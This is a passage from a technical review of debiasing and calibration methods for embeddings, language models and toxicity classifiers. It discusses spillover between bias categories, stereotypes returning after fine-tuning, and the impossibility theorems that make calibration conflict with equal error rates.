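Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings. Both methods define a word's bias by how far its vector points along the gender direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

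$$\mathrm{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

Hard-Debiased subtracts the gender component from the embedding of every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". GN-GloVe instead trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

By this definition, both methods work well. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A little algebra explains why. If $g$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one, then removing it from two words $u$ and $v$ changes their dot product to

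$$u' \cdot v' = u \cdot v - (u \cdot g)(v \cdot g).$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a gender component of 0.3. Removing that component lowers their dot product by only 0.09, to 0.51. Scaling the shortened vectors back to length one gives a similarity of 0.56, so the two words stay neighbours.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, as measured in the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier to recognize the original gender of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. In a third test, they correlated each word's original bias with the share of male-associated words among its nearest neighbours.

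| Test | Hard-Debiased, before and after | Ordinary GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |

Some of this grouping reflects subject matter. The extreme words include "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the male side and "breastfeeding" and "bra" on the female side, and any useful embedding would separate sport from motherhood. A list of professions is a better test of stereotypes, and the correlation persisted there too, though it fell from 0.747 to 0.606 for Hard-Debiased and from 0.820 to 0.792 for GN-GloVe.

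The geometry does not carry over directly to modern models, which compute a new vector for a word in each context. The losses in HEIMAT and BiasEdit also act on output probabilities instead of a single direction. But a method can still score well on the measure it optimizes and leave the same information available in another form. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men based on words that never mention gender. Fine-tuning a calibrated language model on hiring data carries the same risk, because the new classifier can use whatever information remains in the model's internal representations.

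### Side effects on other categories

Chand and colleagues tested whether reducing one kind of stereotype changes the others. Two of their four techniques apply the projection idea to language models. They ran pairs such as "He is" and "She is" through a model, took the differences between its internal vectors, and extracted the main direction $v$ of those differences. They then removed that direction from the internal vector $h$ while the model was running:

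$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Logit steering does this in the second-to-last layer and, despite its name, does not adjust the logits directly. Activation patching does it in the last five layers. Prompt debiasing puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes and examples of neutral statements before the text. Of the four techniques, only BiasEdit changes the model's weights.

The study applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, profession, race or religion one at a time, for a total of 160 interventions. It then tested every altered model on all four categories, giving 640 evaluations. The main measure was ICAT, StereoSet's combined score for language ability and neutrality. ICAT improved significantly for the targeted category in 33 of 160 evaluations (20.6%) and got significantly worse for untargeted categories in about 151 of 480 (31.5%).

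These two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is the share of targeted scores that improved and the other is the share of untargeted scores that got worse. To show that bias moved from the target to other categories, a study would also need to report the share of targeted scores that got worse and the share of untargeted scores that improved.

On average, the combined score for professions fell by about the same amount whether the interventions targeted profession stereotypes (3.16 points) or racial stereotypes (3.20 points). Interventions against racial stereotypes also lowered the score for race, by 1.70 points. These results look more like general damage to the models than like a stereotype moving from one category to another.

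### Weight changes, steering and prompts compared

The overall percentages combine one method that changes weights with three that do not. Chand and colleagues also report how often each technique lowered the stereotype score in the category it targeted.

| Technique | What it changes | Runs with a lower stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Weights in one layer | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| Prompt debiasing | The prompt | 45.0% (18 of 40) |
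| Activation patching | Internal vectors in five layers | 42.5% (17 of 40) |
| Logit steering | Internal vectors in one layer | 35.0% (14 of 40) |

An intervention that changed the scores at random would lower them about half the time, usually in 14 to 26 of 40 independent runs. Only BiasEdit falls outside that range. The steering and prompting methods often did not reduce bias, so their side effects had no reduction to offset.

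BiasEdit's rate also needs some caution, because any fall counts as a success. A drop from 52 to 40 counts even though it leaves the model further from neutral. The researchers also trained BiasEdit's editor networks on StereoSet items, apparently including some they later used for testing, which would favour it in the targeted category. On the other hand, they edited the second-to-last layer of every model, while Xu and colleagues had chosen the layers that worked best for each one. BiasEdit's effects varied far more than those of the other techniques. It produced the three most helpful side effects in the study, but in one of those cases the language-modelling score fell by more than 20%.

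### What a lower combined score means

ICAT can fall even when stereotyping decreases. If an intervention lowers the stereotype score from 60 to 58 and the language-modelling score from 90 to 80, ICAT falls from 72 to 67.2, although the model prefers stereotypes less often. Worse language modelling probably explains many of the ICAT losses in this way, because the average language-modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, with the largest drops mostly in the smaller ones.

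It does not explain all of them. The average stereotype score rose in Gemma-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-3B, and Qwen-3B also became less coherent. Chand and colleagues plotted changes in the stereotype score alone and found many interventions that lowered it in the targeted category but raised it elsewhere. This is direct evidence of harmful spillover, although they do not report how many interventions did this.

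Religion had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful side effects. Chand and colleagues suggest that models store religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and occupations because people in the training text discuss them together. They also mention that the small number of test items on religion could explain the result. The test has 78 items on religion and 976 on race, so if an intervention reversed one preference in eight at random, the religion score would typically move by about 4 points and the race score by about 1. Removing a random direction from the same layers would help to show whether the side effects come from shared storage or from general disturbance to the model.

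The study is therefore good evidence that testing only the targeted category can miss harm, but weak evidence about how often calibration causes such harm. Its test items are also of the whole-sentence type, in which Blodgett and colleagues found no sound examples, and its models have at most 7 billion parameters, which may make them easier to damage than larger ones.

### Spillover that reduces bias

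The results are more favourable for HEIMAT, which trains a model to make the same predictions for different groups. Lan and colleagues trained five masked models on prompts about gender and race only, then tested them on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs, using a French version for two of the models. The table covers the seven categories not targeted in training.

| Model | Categories that moved closer to 50 | Average distance from 50, before and after |
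|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 of 7 | 13.2, 8.5 |
| ALBERT | 4 of 7 | 14.8, 11.0 |
| TinyBERT | 6 of 7 | 8.8, 7.3 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 5 of 7 | 9.1, 10.6 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 6 of 7 | 14.4, 11.0 |

Scores moved towards neutral in 26 of 35 cases, but some of the others moved much further away. TinyBERT's score for sexual orientation rose from 47.6 to 65.5. CamemBERT's score for disability rose from 62.1 to 77.3, which is why its average distance from neutral increased. CamemBERT's score for nationality fell from 62.5 to 37.9, so a strong preference for stereotypes became an almost equally strong preference against them.

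Lan and colleagues suggest that social biases are linked inside a model, so that reducing one helps to reduce others. Chand and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why reducing one bias can make others worse. Shared features can produce either result, because an update can push a related stereotype towards neutral or away from it.

Random disturbance could also explain some of the improvements, because it tends to pull extreme scores towards 50. If an update replaced a third of a model's preferences with coin flips, a score of 71 would fall to about 64 without the model learning anything about fairness. HEIMAT barely changed the models' average results on language-understanding tasks, which makes severe damage unlikely, but a smaller disturbance could still have contributed.

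Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, BiasUnlearn, does not separate related biases either. Their example is race and religion, which overlap in many regions and which a model may represent with the same features. BiasUnlearn's checks during training can catch harmful spillover among StereoSet's four categories, but not spillover into age or disability.

### Stereotypes that return after further training

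Many people fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task, so a correction has to survive training that its developers do not control. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and colleagues studied this problem and named the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that stereotypes learned in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour after a model is adapted to a task. According to *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (Liu, Afshari and colleagues, 2024), Steed and colleagues concluded that debiasing a model beforehand does not help reduce bias in the fine-tuned tasks.

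An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported more optimistic results in tests on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added objective to reduce bias. They then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective, and they reported that the approach was effective. The findings may differ because this correction came from training on tasks, so it may have suited later tasks better than a general correction would.

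Liu, Afshari and colleagues measured how much bias returns after fine-tuning. They debiased BERT by training it on news text in which they had balanced male and female words. Its StereoSet score was then 53.20. They then fine-tuned it on three tasks.

| Task | After debiasing | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 53.20 | 54.53 | 53.55 |
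| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 53.20 | 54.94 | 53.96 |
| Guessing occupations from biographies | 53.20 | 54.78 | 54.67 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought back some of the bias, but probably not most of it. Lan and colleagues report a score of 60.3 for the original BERT on StereoSet's gender items. If the model in this experiment started at a similar level, fine-tuning restored about a fifth to a quarter of the bias that debiasing had removed. The increases are also small, since 1.5 points would be about four of the 242 gender items that Chand and colleagues used. The figures are averages over three runs, and the score rose on all three tasks, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

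The task data affected how much bias returned. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the share of training sentences with female words from none to all, and the number of training examples from 100 to 10,000. The debiased model's score peaked at around 55 after fine-tuning, but it stayed close to its starting value with smaller training sets. The researchers conclude from these experiments, without claiming a proof, that if the task data are biased, the fine-tuned model's score will be roughly equal to or higher than the debiased model's.

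The last column of the table shows a remedy, ProSocialTuning. It penalizes changes to the attention heads (the parts of a model that control which words influence one another) that debiasing had successfully altered:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{k} c_k\,\|\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{debiased}}\|^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the weights of head $k$, $c_k$ is larger for heads that matter more to task performance, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty prevented more than half of the increase on the two sentence tasks and almost none of it on the biographies. Yet the biographies showed the largest improvement in the finished system, where measured bias fell from 0.013 to 0.003. The StereoSet score barely reflected that improvement, which is another case where an internal measure did not predict an application measure.

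The finished systems also provide evidence that earlier debiasing has some benefit. Debiasing beforehand lowered the measured bias in all six combinations of model (BERT or RoBERTa) and task. The reduction was negligible for BERT on the entailment task (0.021 to 0.020) and considerable for RoBERTa on biographies (0.030 to 0.018). Task performance also fell in all six, by 3 to 9 points. Shorter debiasing reduced BERT's accuracy on biographies less, but also removed less of the measured bias. Accuracy was 72.2% without debiasing, 70.8% after 25 passes through the debiasing text and 66.8% after the full 150, while measured bias was 0.018, 0.015 and 0.013, respectively.

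### Moving a correction between models

Liu and colleagues' transfer experiment with BiasUnlearn appears to contradict these results. Debiasing weights trained on the base models worked nearly as well in the instruction-following versions (53.6 for Mistral-7B and 50.8 for Llama3-8B) as weights trained directly on those versions (49.2 and 48.4). The transfer barely lowered Mistral-7B's language-modelling score and lowered Llama3-8B's by 1.2 points.

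From this, Liu and colleagues infer that once a base model is unbiased, the models people fine-tune from it will be essentially unbiased too. But their experiment applied the steps in a different order. Let $W$ be the base model's weights, $D$ the debiasing change, and $F(W)$ the change that later training makes to a model that starts from $W$. The transferred model and the model that a user would get by fine-tuning a debiased one are

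$$W + F(W) + D \qquad \text{and} \qquad W + D + F(W + D).$$

The two are equal only if later training changes the debiased model exactly as it would have changed the original. In the transfer experiment, the researchers added $D$ last, so no later training could undo it. In the BERT experiments, debiasing came before the later training, and some of the bias came back.

The transfer shows that the base and instruction-following versions share enough structure for one correction to work on both. This suggests that developers could save the correction and add it again after fine-tuning. They would still need to test the result each time. Llama3-8B's score for religion, for example, went from 61.2 to 46.0 after the transfer, slightly past neutral.

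### Evidence from chat models

Relearning stereotypes from task data is less of a concern for large chat models, because most people adapt them with prompts, without changing the weights. For these models, the question is whether a stereotype learned in pretraining persists despite the developer's further training and the user's instructions.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. Each sentence in this benchmark mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated the rate at which the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, minus the rate when it was female. They did this twice, first using the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as continuations, then using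 its answers to multiple-choice questions.

The two sets of differences had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, so occupations kept their relative positions, but the bias may still have shrunk. For example, if the differences for three jobs go from 40, −20 and 10 points to 20, −10 and 5, the correlation is 1 although the bias has halved. Similarly, the average difference in Llama 3 70B, ignoring direction, fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points, with a correlation of 0.94.

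Instruction tuning also left the pattern in place. The correlation between the base and instruction-tuned versions was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, though the average difference fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points for Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that these stereotypes form in pretraining and persist through later training.

Prompts meant to reduce the bias had very uneven effects on Llama 3 8B:

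| Added to the prompt | Average difference | Correlation with the original pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| A request to explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders, with the original terms restored later | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| A claim that all members of an occupation have the less stereotypical gender | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| The same claim about most members | 9.3 | −0.47 |

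The negative correlations indicate that debiasing overcorrected. With the claim about all members, the model's accuracy on clear sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 98.4% to 80.5%, while its accuracy on clear sentences that went against the stereotype rose from 91.5% to 95.4%. The average difference shrank, but much of what remained was in the opposite direction. The placeholder method also did less to break the pattern in other models, with correlations of 0.88 for Llama 3 70B, 0.93 for Falcon and 0.95 for Mistral.

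Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied whether training on one category of bias spills over into others. They used direct preference optimization on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender to teach three chat models to prefer the correct answer, then tested the models on the other categories. Overall accuracy rose in every category for every model, but physical appearance was a consistent exception when the questions were separated by type.

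| Model | Ambiguous questions, before and after | Questions with enough information, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8%, 77.8% | 47.3%, 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6%, 43.3% | 68.0%, 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1%, 85.7% | 66.9%, 75.6% |

Llama 3.1 also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. For Qwen, the size of the change is a better guide than the published significance tests, because one reported p-value is 1.611, above the maximum possible value of 1.

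Paraschou and colleagues interpret the losses as worsening fairness, but they report only accuracy. The table shows more mistakes on ambiguous questions and fewer on questions with enough information, which is what would happen if a model became more willing to name a person. After training, Llama 3.1 answered 56.7% of the ambiguous questions about appearance incorrectly. Its BBQ bias score on those questions would be zero if the wrong answers were evenly split between stereotypes and their opposites, and 0.57 if they all followed stereotypes. Greater willingness to answer cannot fully explain the results, because the same model's accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose from 68.5% to 80.1%. The training and test questions also share a format, so some of the gains in other categories may come from learning how to answer BBQ questions.

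Models can also pass direct tests of bias but fail indirect ones. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that models trained to be explicitly unbiased still form implicit biased associations. They also describe a comparison by Sun and colleagues (2025) of Llama 3 70B models with and without alignment training, which teaches a model to follow human values. When a question was ambiguous, the early layers of the aligned models often failed to represent race as a concept. This probably kept their safeguards from activating, so the training may have increased implicit bias. An equalizing loss could plausibly carry a similar risk, because a model can satisfy it by ignoring group words.

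None of these four studies tests calibration. Sivakumar and colleagues changed the prompts, Paraschou and colleagues trained on correct answers, and the other two examined the effects of general alignment training. The closest evidence comes from BiasUnlearn. Training with this method on StereoSet lowered BBQ bias scores in the instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, but the scores remained much higher on ambiguous questions than on those with enough information to answer.

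## What calibration does to gaps between social groups

Fine-tuning a model to treat groups alike requires access to its weights, while correcting its outputs does not. But subtracting one constant from every text's log-odds leaves the gaps between groups unchanged, as the earlier example of two toxicity classifiers showed. It does change how often a classifier makes mistakes about each group, which can look like a reduction in social bias.

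### One constant for every group

Suppose a classifier's log-odds of "toxic" are one unit higher when a comment mentions group B than when the same comment mentions group A. For group A, the log-odds average −1 for harmless comments and 2 for toxic ones. For group B, they average 0 and 3. All four distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier flags any comment with log-odds above zero.

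| Constant subtracted | Harmless comments flagged, A and B | Toxic comments missed, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9%, 50.0% | 2.3%, 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.3%, 15.9% | 15.9%, 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.1%, 2.3% | 50.0%, 15.9% |

The log-odds gap is 1 in every row. Subtracting 2 shrinks the gap in false alarms from 34 points to 2 but widens the gap in missed toxic comments from 2 points to 34. A paper that reported only false alarms could present this correction as a large gain in fairness.

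Subtracting an extra 1 from group B's comments alone would make the groups identical. This works here because the shift is the same for harmless and toxic comments. It also requires knowing which group each comment is about, and null inputs cannot provide that information.

The version of PMI in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* is an exception, because its reference point depends on the comment. Subtracting that reference point could remove part of a group gap, but it could also remove evidence that a comment is toxic.

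Recent models still have gaps between groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four commercial models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with the name of one of seven groups at a time. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless statements) above 95%. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

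The models' explanations suggest why a constant would not help. The models often described a hateful statement about women as personal dislike of an individual, but recognized the same statement about another group as an attack on that group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the answers clearly differ between groups.

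No experiment appears to have measured gaps between social groups before and after contextual calibration, batch calibration or a similar correction. In the closest test, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small masked model, on 160,000 online comments. Surana then used held-out comments to choose a separate cut-off for each group, bringing its error rate as close as possible to the rate for comments that mention no group.

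Even separate cut-offs barely helped. The gap for comments about white people fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana attributes this to a small number of harmless comments that the model confidently rates as toxic. That explanation does not fit this model well, because it assigned a toxicity probability above 90% to at most 0.5% of the harmless comments in the three groups examined.

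A likelier reason is that the model is poor at distinguishing toxic from harmless comments about some groups. A random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one 94% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time among comments about white people. Changing the cut-off can't fix this because it doesn't change how the comments are ranked. The held-out data probably also contained only a few hundred comments about each group, too few to choose a cut-off precisely.

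### Confidence calibration within groups

Confidence calibration can be required of each group separately, so that 70% of the comments about any group that a classifier rates 70% toxic really are toxic:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p,\; G = g) = p \quad \text{for every probability } p \text{ and group } g.$$

Here $Y = 1$ means that a comment is toxic, $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's probability and $G$ is the group.

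Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, $T$, chosen on labelled data. Values above 1 make the model less confident. With $T = 2$, a log-odds gap of 1 between groups shrinks to 0.5, but with two labels and a 50% cut-off, no prediction changes. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, sorts the labelled examples by score and fits a step function whose probabilities never fall as the score rises.

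Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three parameters:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a \log \hat{p} - b \log(1 - \hat{p}) + k$$

Here $q$ is the corrected probability. Setting $a = b = 1/T$ and $k = 0$ gives temperature scaling. Setting $a = b = 1$ subtracts a constant from the log-odds, as a correction for label bias does. This constant comes from labelled outcomes, whereas contextual calibration derives its constant from null inputs.

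A single calibration curve cannot correct errors that differ between groups. Suppose a classifier gives many comments an 80% probability of being toxic. 80% of those that mention no group are toxic, but only 50% of those that mention one particular group are. Any shared curve gives all these comments the same new probability, which must be wrong for at least one of the two sets.

Surana's model had an expected calibration error of 0.010 on comments that mention no group, but the error ranged from 0.039 for comments about women to 0.144 for comments about Jewish people. The best temperature was 1.0, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because the model was already well calibrated on average.

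Some of the difference comes from sample size. With few comments, chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. These gaps bias the calibration error upward because each one is counted as positive, so they can't cancel out. The test set had only 83 comments about Jewish people, compared with 18,217 that mentioned no group. Surana's estimates lie near the bottom of their confidence intervals, as this bias would cause them to.

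Surana also tried a training method called Group DRO, which puts more weight on whichever group the model currently handles worst. The differences in calibration error between groups became too small to distinguish from chance, but mainly because the error on comments that mention no group rose from 0.010 to 0.118, leaving the classifier's probabilities about equally unreliable for all groups.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) gives a more optimistic theoretical result: under general conditions, a model with low prediction error is often calibrated within groups without special effort. However, a group that makes up 1% of the data has little effect on the average error, so a low average is weak evidence that the model is calibrated for that group.

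People belong to several groups at once, which complicates the obvious remedy of fitting a separate calibration curve for each group. If women and Black people have separate curves, for example, it is unclear which one to use for a Black woman. Multicalibration instead requires one predictor to have a low calibration error in every listed group, even when the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to language models.

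Details about a person can also worsen a model's calibration when the question is not about groups. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that adding a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions lowered most models' accuracy. Their confidence also fell, but not by enough to keep them calibrated.

### Gender-ECE and what counts as correct

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured confidence calibration in six open models that had to choose between male and female pronouns. One of their sentences ends "the legal case was won by him", and the alternative ends in "her". They computed the calibration error separately for the sentences where the model preferred the male pronoun and those where it preferred the female one, then averaged the two:

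$$\text{Gender-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{male}} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{female}}\right)$$

The table gives their results on GenderLex, a set of sentences that end with the pronoun.

| Model | Male pronoun | Female pronoun | Gender-ECE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.107 | 0.110 |
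| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.003 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.081 | 0.217 | 0.149 | 0.136 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.267 | 0.126 |

Gender-ECE averages the errors for male and female pronouns, so it does not measure the gap between them. Qwen and Llama have almost the same score, although Qwen's error is three times as high for female pronouns as for male ones and Llama's two errors are nearly equal. The last column, which gives the difference between the two errors, is more informative about fairness.

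The model counts as correct when it prefers the pronoun that human annotators marked as fitting the stereotype. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore agree with the stereotype very often, as long as its confidence matched how often it agreed.

Sabir and colleagues also split the sentences by the annotators' label instead of the model's choice. On WinoBias, this gave Gemma-2 a calibration error of 0.067 for sentences labelled male and 0.895 for those labelled female. They interpret this as much worse calibration for female pronouns, but label bias would produce the same pattern. A model that always chose the male pronoun with 93% confidence would have errors of 0.07 for sentences labelled male and 0.93 for those labelled female. Splitting by label can give large errors even when a model is well calibrated overall. If a model always chose the male pronoun with 60% confidence and was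 right 60% of the time, its overall error would be zero, but its errors for the two groups would be 0.40 and 0.60.

Beta calibration cut the models' calibration error on WinoBias by about two thirds. It also raised their accuracy, which here means how often they chose the stereotypical pronoun, from 61.1% to 76.4% for Qwen and from 65.8% to 74.9% for Llama. Beta calibration probably removed a general preference for one pronoun, so the occupations and other words in the sentence influenced the choice more. This would also explain why isotonic regression gave similar results and temperature scaling failed, since dividing the logits by a constant cannot remove such a preference. Sabir and colleagues state that these methods do not mitigate bias.

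### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated within every group can still make more mistakes about one of them. This problem caused a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

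Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that one largely follows from the other. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are true positives. Let PPV be the precision, the share of flagged cases that are true positives, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - \mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \mathrm{FNR}).$$

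The formula comes from counting. For example, a classifier might label 100 comments about each of two groups, and in both groups catch 80% of the toxic comments with a precision of 80%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 50 | 20 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 10 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

Harmless comments about group 1 are four times as likely to be flagged as those about group 2, although a flag is equally reliable for both groups. Raising group 2's false-positive rate to 0.20 would equalize the error rates, but 16 harmless comments would then be flagged along with the 16 toxic ones, and precision for group 2 would fall to 50%.

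In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, without assuming a cut-off. Calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who are actually negative, and equal average scores across groups for people who are actually positive can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

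The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. If true negatives score $x$ on average and true positives $y$, then

$$(1 - p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives $x + y = 1$ and $4x + y = 1$. Both equations hold only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so every prediction must be certain and correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result applies to both human judges and algorithms.

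### Assumptions and replies

These theorems assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, so if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way. The base rate of toxic comments similarly depends on who labelled the comments and how researchers collected them.

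The theorems also do not make every gap unavoidable. Wang and Song used the same hateful and harmless templates for all seven groups, so the base rates in their test were equal by design, and the theorems do not explain why their models missed more hateful statements about women.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) replies that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates once a cut-off turns them into decisions. For example, suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic and 20% of harmless comments in both groups in the table. In group 1, 80% of the flagged and 20% of the unflagged comments are toxic. In group 2, the figures are 50% and about 6%. If the classifier uses these percentages as its scores, it is calibrated within each group, and a cut-off of 40% gives both groups the same error rates.

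This doesn't contradict either theorem. The average score for harmless comments is still 0.32 in group 1 and 0.15 in group 2, and a flagged comment still has an 80% chance of being harmful in one group and a 50% chance in the other. The solution is useful if people see only the decisions, and less useful if they also see and act on the scores.

Another approach is to keep calibration and equalize only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, proved that this is sometimes possible, but only by making predictions worse for the group that the classifier serves better. Their method replaces the predictions for a random share $\alpha$ of that group with the group's base rate.

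For example, let the base rates again be 0.5 and 0.2, and let the average score for true negatives be 0.15 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2. Giving everyone in group 2 the base rate would raise its figure to 0.20, so matching group 1 requires

$$\alpha = \frac{0.15 - 0.05}{0.20 - 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Two thirds of group 2 would lose their individual predictions. The other error, the average probability that the classifier gives to "negative" for true positives, would rise from 0.20 to 0.60 in group 2 and stay at 0.15 in group 1, so equalizing one error would widen the gap in the other from 0.05 to 0.45.

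Pleiss and colleagues tried this on three datasets. For heart disease, equalizing a weighted mix of both errors made predictions only slightly worse. For income, equalizing underestimates between men and women widened the gap in overestimates. For COMPAS, equalizing false positives was impossible, because even giving every white defendant the base rate would not have raised their average score enough.

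They conclude that it may be best to choose either calibration or equal error rates. The choice depends on whom each kind of error harms. In content moderation, false alarms silence people who write about their own identity, while misses leave abuse online. Where better data or features are available for the group the model serves less well, using them is the most attractive option, because it can reduce both errors without harming anyone else.

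There may be no single answer for a general-purpose language model. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that fairness criteria of this kind become intractable for a model with so many uses, populations and sensitive attributes. Base rates and the consequences of errors would vary between uses.

### Better probabilities, worse estimates of a gap

Calibration can also backfire when researchers use classifiers to measure gaps between groups. Many researchers who study racial disparities have no record of people's race, so they infer it from names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested how well this works on 19,998 voters in North Carolina. The state's voter file records self-reported race, so they knew the true gaps between white and Black voters in the sample: 20.4% of white and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, and white voters were 4.3 years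 older on average.

The standard tool, BISG, estimates the probability that a voter belongs to each racial group. It uses how common the voter's surname is in each group and the racial makeup of their neighbourhood. Pipal and colleagues passed these probabilities to BIRDiE, a statistical method that jointly estimates race and an outcome such as party registration.

They then calibrated the BISG probabilities with a regression. They fitted it on half of the voters to relate the probabilities to self-reported race, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves. The regression did not use party or age, and this step did not involve a language model.

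| | True value | Original BISG | Calibrated BISG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable race is correct | – | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Estimated gap in Democratic registration | 52.9 points | 54.9 points | 63.2 points |
| Estimated gap in age | 4.3 years | 3.8 years | 8.1 years |

Calibration improved the predictions of race but made both gap estimates worse. The error in the registration gap grew from 2.0 to 10.3 points, and the estimated age gap was almost twice the true gap. Adding language models' answers to the regression raised accuracy to as much as 81.4%, but both gap estimates were still further from the truth than those from the original BISG.

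Calibrated probabilities do not guarantee a correct gap. Suppose half the voters in a sample are Black and half are white, and each voter is assigned a 50% probability of being either. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if a researcher uses them as weights, both groups' averages include every voter equally, and the estimated gap is zero whatever the true gap is. A less extreme version of this occurred in the study, where weighting by the probabilities from another tool, pyethnicity, gave the share of Black voters to within 0.3 points but understated the registration gap by 32 points.

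The example does not explain BIRDiE's errors, because BIRDiE is designed to avoid this dilution and erred in the opposite direction after calibration. BIRDiE assumes that a voter's name does not help predict party or age once race and location are known. First names could violate this assumption for age because they go in and out of fashion, but BISG uses only surnames. The study does not establish why calibration made the estimates worse.

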